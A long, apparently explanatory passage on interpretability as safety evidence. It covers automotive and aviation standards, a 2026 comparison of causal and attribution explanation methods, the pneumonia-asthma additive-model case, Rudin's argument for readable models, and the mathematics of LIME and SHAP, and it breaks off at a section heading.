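If the explanation shows that version 4.2 relies on stripes, the main claim, about interpretability, holds, but the manufacturer still should not sell the detector in the second city. The interpretability claim only supports a separate safety claim, that the rate of missed pedestrians will stay low on the new streets. The safety claim also needs tests on those streets. The weakest part of the argument is probably the assumption that a method that finds planted shortcuts will also find accidental ones, which may be subtler.

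### Evidence that the car standards require

The fifth step is to decide what kind of evidence would support the claim. Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues at NVIDIA examined this step for automated driving in *Output Type Before Quality* (2026). They took requirements from four publications and checked which explanation methods produce the kind of output each requirement calls for.

ISO 26262 covers hazards that arise from faults in a car's electronics. ISO 21448, which replaced ISO/PAS 21448, covers hazards that arise without a fault, for example when a working camera cannot cope with glare. *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (Fresz, Göbels and colleagues, 2024) notes that ISO 21448 recommends analysing interpretability to show that a model's decisions rest on relevant data and not on accidental features of the images. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024,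 deals specifically with AI in road vehicles and treats explainability as a safety-related property. The fourth publication is AMLAS.

Priyadershi and colleagues derived 19 criteria from these documents and assigned them to seven stages: four to hazard identification, two to safety requirements, three to data management, one to model development, two to verification, three to monitoring during operation and four to incident investigation. The criteria for hazard identification require that an explanation contain a directed chain from cause to effect, state the size of the effect, control for confounding (a hidden common cause that makes two things look connected) and list the conditions that trigger the hazard.

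They then scored six classes of method. The first three were SHAP, which is a feature attribution method, Grad-CAM, which produces heatmaps from a network's internal layers, and counterfactual explanations. Two more were based on cause and effect, namely causal tracing and structural causal models, which combine a graph of causes and effects with equations for the size of each effect. The last was chain-of-causation traces, which are short structured texts generated by a driving model that give its action, the object concerned and a reason.

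A method receives 2 points if its type of output satisfies a criterion, 1 if it does so partly and 0 if it cannot. The score does not depend on the quality of a particular explanation, so a causal graph receives 2 points for containing arrows even if many of them are wrong.

| Method | Criteria satisfied | Partly satisfied | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural causal model | 16 | 3 | 0 |
| Causal tracing | 9 | 7 | 3 |
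| Counterfactual explanation | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| SHAP | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Chain-of-causation trace | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| Grad-CAM | 2 | 3 | 14 |

For each stage, Priyadershi and colleagues compare the better of the two causal methods with the best of the other four:

gap = (best causal score − best non-causal score) / (2 × number of criteria).

Hazard identification has four criteria, so the maximum score is 8. The structural causal model scores 8 and the best non-causal method, counterfactual explanation, scores 3, a gap of (8 − 3)/8 = 62.5%. Priyadershi and colleagues consider causal methods necessary at any stage where the gap reaches 30%, which for a stage with four criteria means a lead of at least three points. Incident investigation and data management also pass this threshold, each with a gap of 50%. At the other four stages, the causal methods tie with the best alternative or score lower.

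The same stages qualify at any threshold up to 50%, and changing any single score by one step does not alter the three verdicts. In the worst case, such a change reduces the gap to 50% for hazard identification, 37.5% for incident investigation and 33% for data management.

### Why a ranking is not a chain of causes

Engineers working on automated driving use SHAP more than any other explanation method, according to a survey of 84 papers that Priyadershi and colleagues cite. SHAP produces a ranked list of features. ISO/PAS 8800 describes a chain in which a triggering condition activates a fault or weakness, causing an error that can spread through the system. For example, low sun might wash out the image and expose a pedestrian detector's weakness with low contrast, so that it misses a person and the car does not brake.

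Suppose that SHAP ranks image contrast first and the angle of the sun second. Low sun may reduce the contrast, in which case a better sunshade could solve the problem. Or a dirty lens may reduce the contrast while low sun causes separate errors through long shadows, in which case the lens would still need cleaning. Both accounts fit the ranking because it does not show whether one factor affects the other, and more accurate scores would not show this either.

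Priyadershi and colleagues base their argument on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy of three kinds of question. Questions about association concern what tends to occur together. Questions about intervention concern what would happen if somebody changed something. Counterfactual questions concern what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Data about association alone generally cannot answer the other two kinds of question.

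A small calculation shows the difference. Take a data set with equal numbers of daytime and dusk images, each containing one pedestrian. The road is wet in 80% of the dusk images and 20% of the daytime ones. The detector misses 10% of pedestrians at dusk and 2% by day, and a wet road makes no difference to it. Among images with wet roads, the rate of misses is

P(miss | wet) = 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 2% = 8.4%,

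while among images with dry roads it is 3.6%. Wet roads appear to more than double the danger. If engineers made every road in the data set wet, however, half the images would still show dusk and half daytime. Pearl writes such an intervention with the word "do":

P(miss | do(wet)) = 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 2% = 6%.

The figure would still be 6% if every road were dry. An engineer who relied on the association would collect more pictures of wet roads, and the detector would keep missing people at dusk.

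Priyadershi and colleagues place SHAP among the methods that deal only with association. This may be too strict, since some attribution methods intervene on the model by altering its inputs and recording how the output changes. But the result is still one score per feature, with no path from a condition on the road to an error in the car, so the objection about missing arrows holds.

### How far the 2026 result can be trusted

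The result depends on how one reads the standards. Where a standard calls for causal evidence, Priyadershi and colleagues take this to mean evidence about interventions in Pearl's sense. Engineers also use "causal" for any well-reasoned account of how a failure happens, and Priyadershi and colleagues acknowledge that other readings would favour causal methods less. Five of the 19 criteria, including effect size and control of confounding, are their own formalisations of what the clauses imply. They also did all the scoring themselves, but they plan to have outside raters repeat it and promise to downgrade any verdict the raters contest.

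Their pilot study shows that an output of a suitable type can still be far from a correct explanation. They took 1,996 real driving clips and applied seven kinds of disturbance at several severities, which gave 79,840 rows of data including the undisturbed clips. They then ran a driving model on the clips and measured how far its planned path deviated. They ran only SHAP, a structural causal model and chain-of-causation traces, so they scored the other three methods by reasoning alone.

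The fitted causal graph linked brightness, darkness and image noise to path deviation in all ten repetitions. At the strict statistical threshold of 0.01, it contained no link for fog, motion blur, rain or a blocked sensor. Fog appeared at the more usual threshold of 0.05, but the other three were still missing at 0.10. A simple comparison of disturbed and undisturbed clips found an effect for all seven, so a safety engineer who relied on the graph alone would have missed hazards such as rain. Priyadershi and colleagues conclude that the graph's statistical test was too weak for their data, and that a missing link does not mean the disturbance has no effect.

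The simple comparison looks more like an experiment than the correlational evidence Priyadershi and colleagues take it to be, because they applied the disturbances themselves to copies of the same clips. Its results are effects of an intervention in Pearl's sense. The comparison meets the need for a measured effect without any explanation method, but it does not show how rain leads to a wrong manoeuvre. Engineers who can add a disturbance on purpose should probably start with this kind of comparison.

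SHAP did not do well in the pilot either. In one case, extra brightness shifted the planned path by 32 metres as the car approached a stop signal, and SHAP ranked brightness eighth among the possible causes. The causal model identified a symptom further along the chain. Across comparable failures, SHAP placed the true disturbance among its top five features 52.9% of the time. This was a weak test of SHAP, because the model it explained accounted for only about 12% of the variation in path deviation. When the researchers tried to identify the disturbance from later signals in the system, they were right 30.4% of the time. Always guessing the most common answer would have been right 30.8% of the time.

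Engineers can use a ranking to help decide which conditions to test directly. Priyadershi and colleagues accept this use as long as nobody presents the ranking as the main causal evidence in an assurance case.

### What regulators require

Few of the documents that engineers cite about explanations are binding law.

| Document | Status | Content relevant to explanations |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Law, with duties that apply in phases | Users of high-risk systems must be able to interpret the output |
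| ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 | Published standard and specification, not laws in themselves | Analysis of interpretability; chains of cause and effect |
| AMLAS | University guidance | Argument patterns and evidence for each stage of machine learning |
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | Proposal of November 2025 | Detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation |
| EASA's Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 3 | Proposed guidance of June 2026 | Further development of EASA's framework for trustworthy AI |
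| DCB0129 and DCB0160 | NHS clinical safety standards | Hazard log and safety case, with no definition of evidence on interpretability |
| Explainability-Enabled Clinical Safety Framework | One researcher's proposal | Five points at which to add explanations to NHS safety documents |

Under Article 13 of the EU AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, providers of high-risk systems must supply instructions and design the systems so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The article does not prescribe a method such as SHAP or require that anyone be able to read the model. As adopted, the Act's requirements for high-risk systems were to apply from 2 August 2026 for the uses it lists, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027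 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Manufacturers should therefore check the current consolidated text for the date that applies to them.

Article 13 does not apply directly to cars and aircraft, but the EU has to take the Act's requirements into account when it makes rules under the separate laws for those sectors. For aviation, this work falls to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). On 10 November 2025, the agency published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, a non-binding document. According to EASA (2026), it proposes detailed specifications in response to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. On 3 June 2026, the agency published the proposed third issue of its concept paper, which is also non-binding and is meant to support guidance and future rules.

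EASA's approach is to give users, organisations and authorities the information each needs to understand a system's purpose, limits, assumptions and outputs, at a level that suits the safety context. The agency also advises authorities to ask whether the human's planned role is realistic in abnormal conditions, because placing a person "in the loop" is not enough. For example, a pilot with four seconds to respond does not have time to study a heatmap, even a faithful one.

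In the English health service, DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health software and DCB0160 to the organisations that deploy it. Both require a hazard log, a clinical safety case and monitoring after deployment. Gigiu (2025), an independent researcher, points out in *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* that the standards were written for conventional software and do not define what evidence about interpretability should include. Gigiu proposes adding explanations to the existing documents at five points: hazard identification, validation, clinical evaluation, risk control and monitoring after release. The NHS has not adopted the framework, and nobody has tried it in a working hospital.

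Gigiu illustrates the framework with a simulated model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. SHAP scores averaged over many patients show that the model relies heavily on age and white blood cell count and too little on lactate and breathing rate. It could therefore miss patients with unusual symptoms. The safety team records this as a hazard, analyses how the failure could harm a patient and has the model retrained. New explanations then go into the safety case as evidence that the model balances these inputs better.

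Priyadershi and colleagues find SHAP inadequate for hazard identification, yet it is useful at that stage in Gigiu's example. The two positions are compatible because the safety team in the example uses SHAP only to notice where a chain from failure to harm might begin, and works out the chain itself. An assurance case needs such a chain, but a single explanation method does not have to produce all of it. The team would still need tests to show that the suspected weakness leads to missed cases.

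### What certification experts expect

Between January and March 2024, Fresz and colleagues interviewed 15 experts who work on certification about what they expect from explanations. They found the experts, who came from Germany, Austria and Switzerland, through their own professional networks. Twelve saw explanations as at least potentially helpful in certification, but the group's expectations were modest: eight predicted a medium impact, three low to medium, three low and one medium to high.

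The sceptics argued that certifiers can rely on other measures, such as minimum performance figures, or that explanations of complex models are not robust or complete enough. Those in favour had often used explanations successfully to find errors during development. They reasoned that certification exists to prevent harmful defects, so a method that finds some of them should serve as a small piece of evidence alongside tests and formal verification. Almost all the interviewees thought that nobody can truly measure explainability, or at least not without user studies. Many wanted clear requirements, because companies cannot tell what would count as enough.

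Two interviewees described a problem with the certification process. Certifiers check whether a manufacturer's evidence meets the standard, but they generally assume the evidence is correct. An explanation can be wrong without anyone intending to deceive, and different methods can explain the same output differently. So either the manufacturer has to guarantee that an explanation is correct, which Fresz and colleagues consider hardly possible with current methods, or certifiers have to learn enough about the methods to check it themselves.

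EASA's policy on AI-based tools suggests a way to divide this responsibility. If an organisation fully and independently verifies a tool's output, the tool may need no approval of its own. If the organisation relies on the output without that verification, it should have the tool qualified to a level that matches the risk. By the same reasoning, a developer could use an unproven heatmap program to look for faults in a detector and confirm each one by experiment. But a manufacturer that cites the heatmaps as evidence that the detector has no faults of this kind would first have to show how often the program misses them.

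## Choosing a readable model or an explanation added afterwards

Engineers can read a readable model directly, so the manufacturer does not have to show how often its heatmaps miss faults. Choosing such a model sacrifices little accuracy on some tasks but may sacrifice too much on others. Additive models are the best to try first because their accuracy is competitive with that of opaque models on tabular data, which has one row per case and one column per feature.

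### How an additive model works

An additive model computes a separate score for each feature and adds up the scores. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, use a version that also has terms for pairs of features:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

In their main example, y is 1 if a patient dies and 0 if the patient survives, so its expected value E[y] is the probability of death, p. The baseline score is β₀. Each fⱼ depends on one feature, such as age, and each fᵢⱼ depends on two, such as age and cancer. The function g converts p to log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which equal the sum of the scores. Adding one point to this sum multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7.

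An engineer sees each fⱼ as a curve that plots the feature's contribution to the risk against its value, and each pairwise term as a coloured grid. The curves can bend and jump, whereas logistic regression, an older readable method, allows only a straight line for each feature. The training algorithm fits the single-feature curves first and then searches for pairs that account for the remaining errors. The pneumonia model has 46 features and 1,035 possible pairs. Caruana and colleagues kept ten of those pairs, so an engineer has 56 plots to read.

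The curve for age stays at about −0.27 up to the age of 50, crosses zero at about 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. A body temperature above 41.5 °C adds a full point or more. The baseline is −2.197, which corresponds to a 10% probability of death. Suppose that a patient of 86 has such a fever, that the fever adds exactly one point, and that all the other terms contribute zero. The total score is

−2.197 + 0.35 + 1.00 = −0.847,

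which gives a probability of death of

p = 1/(1 + e^0.847) ≈ 30%.

Without the fever's contribution it would be about 14%. These sums are the model's own computation, so they are necessarily faithful to it.

### The pneumonia case

In the mid-1990s, a large project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. The most accurate models were neural networks. The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. On one dataset, a neural network reached 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

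The project also tried an algorithm that learns readable rules. One rule it learned was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real, but it came from the treatment. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. If a hospital had used the rule to decide whom to send home, it would have withheld the care that lowered their risk.

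The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same thing. They knew of ways to repair a network, such as retraining it without asthma patients, but they could not tell what else might need repair. If hospitals also treated pregnant women more intensively, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. They chose logistic regression, in which they could change the weight for asthma by hand.

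Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained their additive model on records of 14,199 patients from the same project. The display for asthma shows a lower risk at "yes" than at "no". A doctor can see that this is the wrong way round without knowing anything about machine learning. The displays for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also showed a suspicious drop in risk. The rule-learning algorithm had produced no rules about chest pain or heart disease, according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a talk at the AAAS, an American scientific society. The researchers of the 1990s had therefore been right to worry about patterns they could not see.

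Engineers can repair such a model in several ways:

- They can set the asthma term to zero. Every curve averages zero over the training patients, so removing one does not bias the other predictions.
- They can redraw the term so that asthma raises the risk, using doctors' knowledge.
- They can add the missing information and retrain. Weld and Bansal (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, suggest recording whether the patient had recently seen a lung specialist.

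Suppose that asthma contributes −0.3. The probability of death for the 86-year-old with a fever then falls from 30% to 24%. Setting the term to zero restores the 30%, and setting it to +0.3 gives 37%. Doctors have to supply the +0.3, because the data contain few asthma patients who went without intensive care. Deleting the asthma column and retraining would be riskier, since the model could then learn part of the same pattern from related features such as wheezing.

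Accuracy on held-out data would not have exposed the problem. The 4,352 test patients came from the same records as the training patients, so those with asthma had also received intensive care. A model that rated them as low-risk was usually right, and repairing it would probably lower its measured accuracy. The test measured how well the model predicted deaths under usual care, but hospitals needed to know the risk for a patient they sent home. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2022) notes that the unrepaired model is correct for a health insurer, which wants to predict deaths under usual care. A clinical trial of the kind London calls for could have revealed the error, but only by exposing asthma patients to it.

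### What a readable model leaves open

An engineer can read a curve correctly and still not know why it has its shape. In the pneumonia model, the risk drops above the age of 100. Caruana and colleagues suspect the drop arose by chance because the data include few patients that old, while Weld and Bansal suggest doctors may treat centenarians more aggressively. The heart-rate curve is flat between 40 and 120 because the data contain no values in that range. Hospital staff had apparently considered those patients normal, and the records list their heart rate as zero.

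Another algorithm may also fit different curves to the same data. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) compares several algorithms for fitting generalised additive models (GAMs) on ten data sets, including the pneumonia data, and reports that they led to different insights. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) describes additive models that predict about equally well but look different. A curve that describes its own model exactly may therefore describe the patients badly. Engineers can guard against this by training several versions and trusting only the parts of a curve that recur.

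A model's size also affects whether an engineer can review it. Caruana and colleagues built another additive model, with 3,956 features and 4,456 terms, to predict whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days. At a minute per term, an engineer would need 74 hours to review them all, compared with less than an hour for the pneumonia model. Caruana and colleagues instead show the terms that matter most for a given patient, which explains that patient's prediction faithfully but leaves the rest of the model unreviewed.

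### Rudin's case for readable models

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that people should build readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. A post-hoc explanation, as Rudin uses the term, is a second model that imitates the first. If it matched the first completely, nobody would need the opaque model, so it must differ in some cases. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and users cannot tell which cases those are.

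Even an explanation that reproduces a model's outputs can misdescribe how the model reached them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores, found that race mattered in it, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so COMPAS could produce the same pattern without using race. Rudin also objects to heatmaps because they show which part of an image a network uses but not how the network uses it. In one example, the heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same on a photograph of a dog.

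Rudin also calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate. For data with meaningful features, Rudin often finds no significant difference in accuracy between readable and more complex models. A list of three rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. In a project on electrical failures in New York, changing the algorithm altered performance by at most 1%, while understanding the results and correcting the data improved it much more.

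Rudin argues that such results occur because limited data often allow many different models to fit almost equally well. The larger this group, which Rudin calls the Rashomon set, the more likely it is to include a readable model. Finding that model can take a lot of computing and expert time. Rudin considers the effort worthwhile for high-stakes decisions and proposes two rules for regulators. The stricter would ban an opaque model wherever an equally accurate readable one exists. The milder would require anyone who introduces an opaque model to report the accuracy of readable alternatives.

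An explanation can be incomplete without being false, so the claim that explanations must be wrong is too strong. Suppose engineers remove the crossing stripes from 1,000 images and the pedestrian detector misses 80 more people. This result is true of the detector, although it leaves out almost everything else the detector does. Rudin's reasoning does show that no explanation simple enough to understand can include everything an opaque model does. This limitation is serious for an assessor whose claim covers every input within the stated use, but less so for a developer looking for one fault. Rudin concedes this about a chest X-ray network that relied on the word "portable", which indicated the type of equipment, writing that even an explained opaque model would have revealed the problem.

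The Rashomon set argument gives developers a good reason to look for a readable model but does not guarantee that they will find one. Rudin says only that such sets are probably often large, so developers have to try to find a readable model for their own data.

### The defence of post-hoc explanations in medicine

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring's *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) accepts that these explanations only approximate a model's reasoning but argues that they can still be useful. Like London, Hatherley and colleagues compare models with human experts, whose stated reasons often do not match how they reached a judgement. An approximate explanation can also help users predict how a change in the input would affect the output, which the paper counts as a form of understanding.

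Their strongest evidence is a 2024 experiment by Senoner and colleagues, in which radiologists used an AI system to look for lung lesions in chest X-rays. The radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when the system also highlighted parts of the image. They followed more of its correct predictions and overruled more of its wrong ones. Hatherley and colleagues suggest ways to reduce the risk that clinicians accept explanations too readily, such as making them record their own judgement before they see the system's.

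The experiment is good evidence that post-hoc explanations can be useful. However, it concerns clinicians who judge one image at a time, and an engineer approving the system needs to know how it behaves on images that nobody has examined. Hatherley and colleagues themselves cite evidence that explanations may not reveal a model's reliance on misleading correlations. The comparison with human experts is also weaker for approval than for daily use, because a fault in a widely sold model affects patients in every hospital that uses it, rather than one doctor's patients.

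### The proposal to move beyond explanations

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a position paper with about 50 contributors, goes further than Rudin in criticising explanations but recommends a different remedy. Its criticism covers post-hoc explanations meant to help end users decide how far to trust complex models such as deep neural networks, and excludes readable models. The paper acknowledges that developers have found explanation methods useful for debugging.

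They argue that these methods face a paradox, because an explanation that follows a network's real computation is too complicated for most users, and simplifying it enough for them to follow makes it unfaithful. They also cite a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure, in which a biased model with explanations reduced diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points and the explanations did not help the clinicians recognise the bias. The drop includes the harm done by the bias itself, so it does not show that the explanations reduced accuracy further. Together with the radiology experiment, the study suggests that explanations may help people work with a sound model, but that people should not rely on them for protection against a faulty one.

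Afroogh and colleagues propose four directions for research:

- qualified experts would check and certify a system's outputs;
- researchers would work out better scientific foundations for AI;
- designers would adapt systems to particular groups of users;
- specialists would keep studying the internal workings of models, without presenting the results as explanations of the world.

Part of the paradox follows from Afroogh and colleagues' definitions. They define a post-hoc explanation as a substitute whose variables or mechanism differ meaningfully from the original's, and conclude that it is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. The result about the missing stripes doesn't fit this definition, since it is easy to understand and true of the detector. But anyone who offered it as a full account of the detector would face the problem that Afroogh and colleagues describe.

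Afroogh and colleagues' proposal to check outputs is close to London's reliabilism, and they too cite acetaminophen, a painkiller whose mechanism remains partly unknown. The pneumonia case is a problem for this position because experts who compared predictions with recorded deaths would have found the asthma predictions accurate. Afroogh and colleagues also want experts to check outputs against established knowledge, which could have exposed the error if they had compared two patients who differed only in asthma. With 46 features, an expert might not think of that comparison, but the additive model's display shows it.

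### Accuracy on tabular data

Whether hospitals lose accuracy by choosing a readable model depends largely on what they compare it with. In *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025) reviewed 143 papers that had tried both kinds of model on a total of 430 data sets. Neither kind consistently performed better. Neural networks tended to do better on larger data sets and those with more features, although this advantage narrowed over time. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) compared seven additive models with seven commonly used models on 20 data sets and concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability.

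*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with stronger competitors, gives a less favourable result. It tested 16 models on 51 data sets. One was the Explainable Boosting Machine, a modern additive model with pairwise terms. It rated the models with Elo scores, which are used in chess to predict who will win. It also measured how much lower the best model's error was than each model's, averaged over the data sets.

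| Tuned model | Readable? | Elo score | Average gap to the lowest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost (boosted decision trees) | No | 1475 | 7.8% |
| LightGBM (boosted decision trees) | No | 1450 | 9.0% |
| Explainable Boosting Machine | Yes | 1236 | 15.0% |
| Random forest (many averaged decision trees) | No | 1150 | 15.9% |

A lead of 239 points means that CatBoost should beat the additive model on about 80% of data sets, though often by a small margin. If the additive model has an AUC of 0.900, its error (1 − AUC) is 0.100, and reducing that error by 15% would give an AUC of 0.915. The results date from 2025, and Erickson and colleagues keep adding models to the benchmark. They left out data that change over time, so the scores do not measure how well models handle drift.

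These findings are compatible. Doohan and colleagues compared additive models only with neural networks, usually basic ones, whereas boosted trees are among the strongest methods for tabular data. Kruschel and colleagues deny that a readable model must always perform worse, but it could still do so on average. On the pneumonia data, Caruana and colleagues' additive model had an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.849 for boosted trees and 0.846 for a random forest.

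*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy when an outcome depends on many features acting together, but remain competitive on small tables of data. Developers may also have to try several kinds of readable model. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 data sets. Explainable Boosting Machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, usually performed best at predicting quantities. No method was consistently best at classification, and the characteristics of a data set did not reliably indicate which method would perform best.

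### Readable models for images

A separate curve for each pixel would be useless, because the same pixel may show an eyelid in one photograph and a cheek in the next. Rudin describes a different attempt to make image classifiers readable, the prototype networks developed by Chen, Li and colleagues. These add a layer to the end of an ordinary neural network. During training, this layer selects parts of the training images as typical examples of each class, such as the head of a particular species of bird. The network then measures how similar the parts of a new photograph are to these prototypes and uses a weighted sum of the similarities to determine the class. An engineer can see which parts matched which prototypes and how much each match contributed.

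Rudin reported that such networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks the researchers had built them from, though harder to train. This evidence is early and comes from classifying birds, which is much simpler than finding every pedestrian in a street.

Prototype networks are also only partly readable, because the layers that turn an image into features for comparison with the prototypes are those of an ordinary, opaque network. If the gaze detector matched a driver's eye to a "top left" prototype, an engineer would see the two patches side by side but not whether the network had matched the position of the pupil or the shadow next to it. The engineer could find out by removing the shadow and checking whether the match changed, as with any opaque network.

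Developers could also use a network to measure the pupil's position and the eyelid's opening, then an additive model to classify the gaze from these measurements. Engineers could then read the additive model and test the network against known positions in the simulator. The design would lose accuracy if gaze direction depended on details that the measurements leave out.

### Conditions that favour each choice

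| Question | Favours a readable model | Favours an opaque model with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| What are the inputs? | A moderate number of features that experts understand | Images, or features with no clear meaning on their own |
| How do the features act? | Mostly singly or in pairs | Many together |
| How much data is there? | A small table | A large data set with many features |
| Did earlier decisions affect the outcomes in the data? | Yes, as in the pneumonia records | No, or engineers can test the effect directly |
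| Can engineers experiment on the inputs? | Only with difficulty | Easily, for example in a simulator |
| Who has to understand the model? | An assessor who must review all of it | A developer investigating particular failures |

The answers may conflict, so developers should measure how much accuracy a readable model would lose before deciding. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with simple models, then trying additive models, then more complex ones. Working in this order also produces the comparison that Rudin's milder rule would require. If the developers choose an opaque model, they still have to test whether its explanations are faithful and whether the intended users understand them.

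Test results can misstate how much accuracy is lost by choosing a readable model when earlier decisions shaped the data. Suppose an opaque model makes 20 fewer dangerous errors than a readable one on 10,000 held-out patients, 500 of whom have asthma. If the opaque model has learned from the records that patients with asthma are low-risk, wrongly sending home 21 of them would more than cancel its advantage. The test would not count those 21 as errors, because the records show that they received intensive care and survived.

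## Computing and checking feature attributions and heatmaps

Developers who choose an opaque model often start with feature attributions, because software can compute them without retraining the model. In medical imaging, they mostly use Grad-CAM. *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer* found that 47 of 127 studies used at least one explanation method, and 31 of those 47 used Grad-CAM.

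LIME and SHAP, two common methods, remove parts of the input and record how the output changes. Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation use values from inside the network. The scores from the four methods therefore mean different things.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which fits a simple linear model that imitates the opaque one near a single input. For a photograph of a driver's eye, the software takes five steps:

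1. It divides the photograph into patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. It makes many altered copies and greys out a random selection of patches in each.
3. It runs the gaze network on every copy and records the probability of, say, "top left".
4. It gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original.
5. It fits a linear model to these results, with one coefficient for each patch, and keeps only a few patches.

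The coefficients are the attributions. In mathematical terms, LIME looks for the linear model g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g).

Here f(z) is the network's output for an altered photograph z, and z′ is a list of ones and zeros showing which patches remain. The weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) falls as the distance D from the original grows, and Ω(g) is a penalty for using too many patches.

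The user has to choose σ, which determines how close counts as "near". Scores can also change when the method is rerun with different random copies, a source of uncertainty that *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that users can fit the linear model to log odds instead of probabilities, but the coefficients then relate less directly to the model's decision.

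LIME can reveal a shortcut that accuracy on held-out data does not. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of held-out posts correctly. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training posts, 99% of them about atheism. But LIME can attribute a prediction only to the parts of the input it removes. If a model labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro", greying out patches will not reveal why, because the tone covers the whole picture.

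### SHAP and the Shapley value

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, uses a formula that game theorists devised to divide a team's winnings among its players. The features are the players and the model's output is the winnings. Let v(S) be the output when the model receives only the features in the set S and the software replaces the rest. The attribution of feature i is the average amount it adds when it joins the others:

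φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)].

M is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that does not include feature i. The factorials give equal weight to every order in which the features could be added.

Suppose the gaze network's probability of "top left" depends on two regions, the pupil (A) and a shadow beside the nose (B). The probability is 0.1 when the software replaces both regions, 0.4 when it keeps only the pupil, 0.3 when it keeps only the shadow, and 0.9 when it keeps both.

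| Order of joining | Added by the pupil (A) | Added by the shadow (B) |
|---|---|---|
| Pupil first | 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 |
| Shadow first | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.35 |

The two scores add up to 0.8, the difference between 0.9 and 0.1. Lundberg and Lee prove that only the Shapley formula meets three conditions: the scores account for the whole output, a missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more.

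Scores that meet these conditions can still be hard to interpret. On its own, the pupil adds 0.3 and the shadow adds 0.2. The remaining 0.3 appears only when both are present, and the formula splits it equally between them. An engineer who sees only the final scores of 0.45 and 0.35 cannot tell that the network is confident only when both regions are present.

Calculating Shapley values exactly also requires the model's output for every combination of features, and 20 features have more than a million combinations. Lundberg and Lee therefore propose Kernel SHAP, which runs the model on a sample of combinations and fits a weighted linear model to the results, as LIME does. They choose the weights so that the coefficients approximate Shapley values.

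### How the baseline changes the answer

Most models cannot accept an input with missing features, so the software has to fill in values for them, called the baseline. In the example, the output for the complete photograph is 0.9 whatever the baseline, but the other three outputs depend on it.

Suppose the engineers now fill the missing regions from an average photograph instead of with grey. The probability becomes 0.3 with neither region, 0.4 with the pupil alone and 0.8 with the shadow alone. The pupil's score is now 0.1 and the shadow's is 0.5, because each region adds that amount in either order. The shadow now seems more important than the pupil, whereas the grey baseline gave the opposite ranking. Both calculations are correct, but they compare the photograph with different baselines.

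The baseline can even reverse the sign of a score. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee give the SHAP value as

φᵢ = wᵢ × (xᵢ − average of xᵢ),

where wᵢ is the feature's weight. If a risk model adds 0.01 for each year of age, a patient of 70 receives +0.2 for age in comparison with patients who average 50, but −0.1 in comparison with patients who average 80. A report that gives SHAP values without the baseline is therefore incomplete, and an assessor should ask for it.

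### Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation

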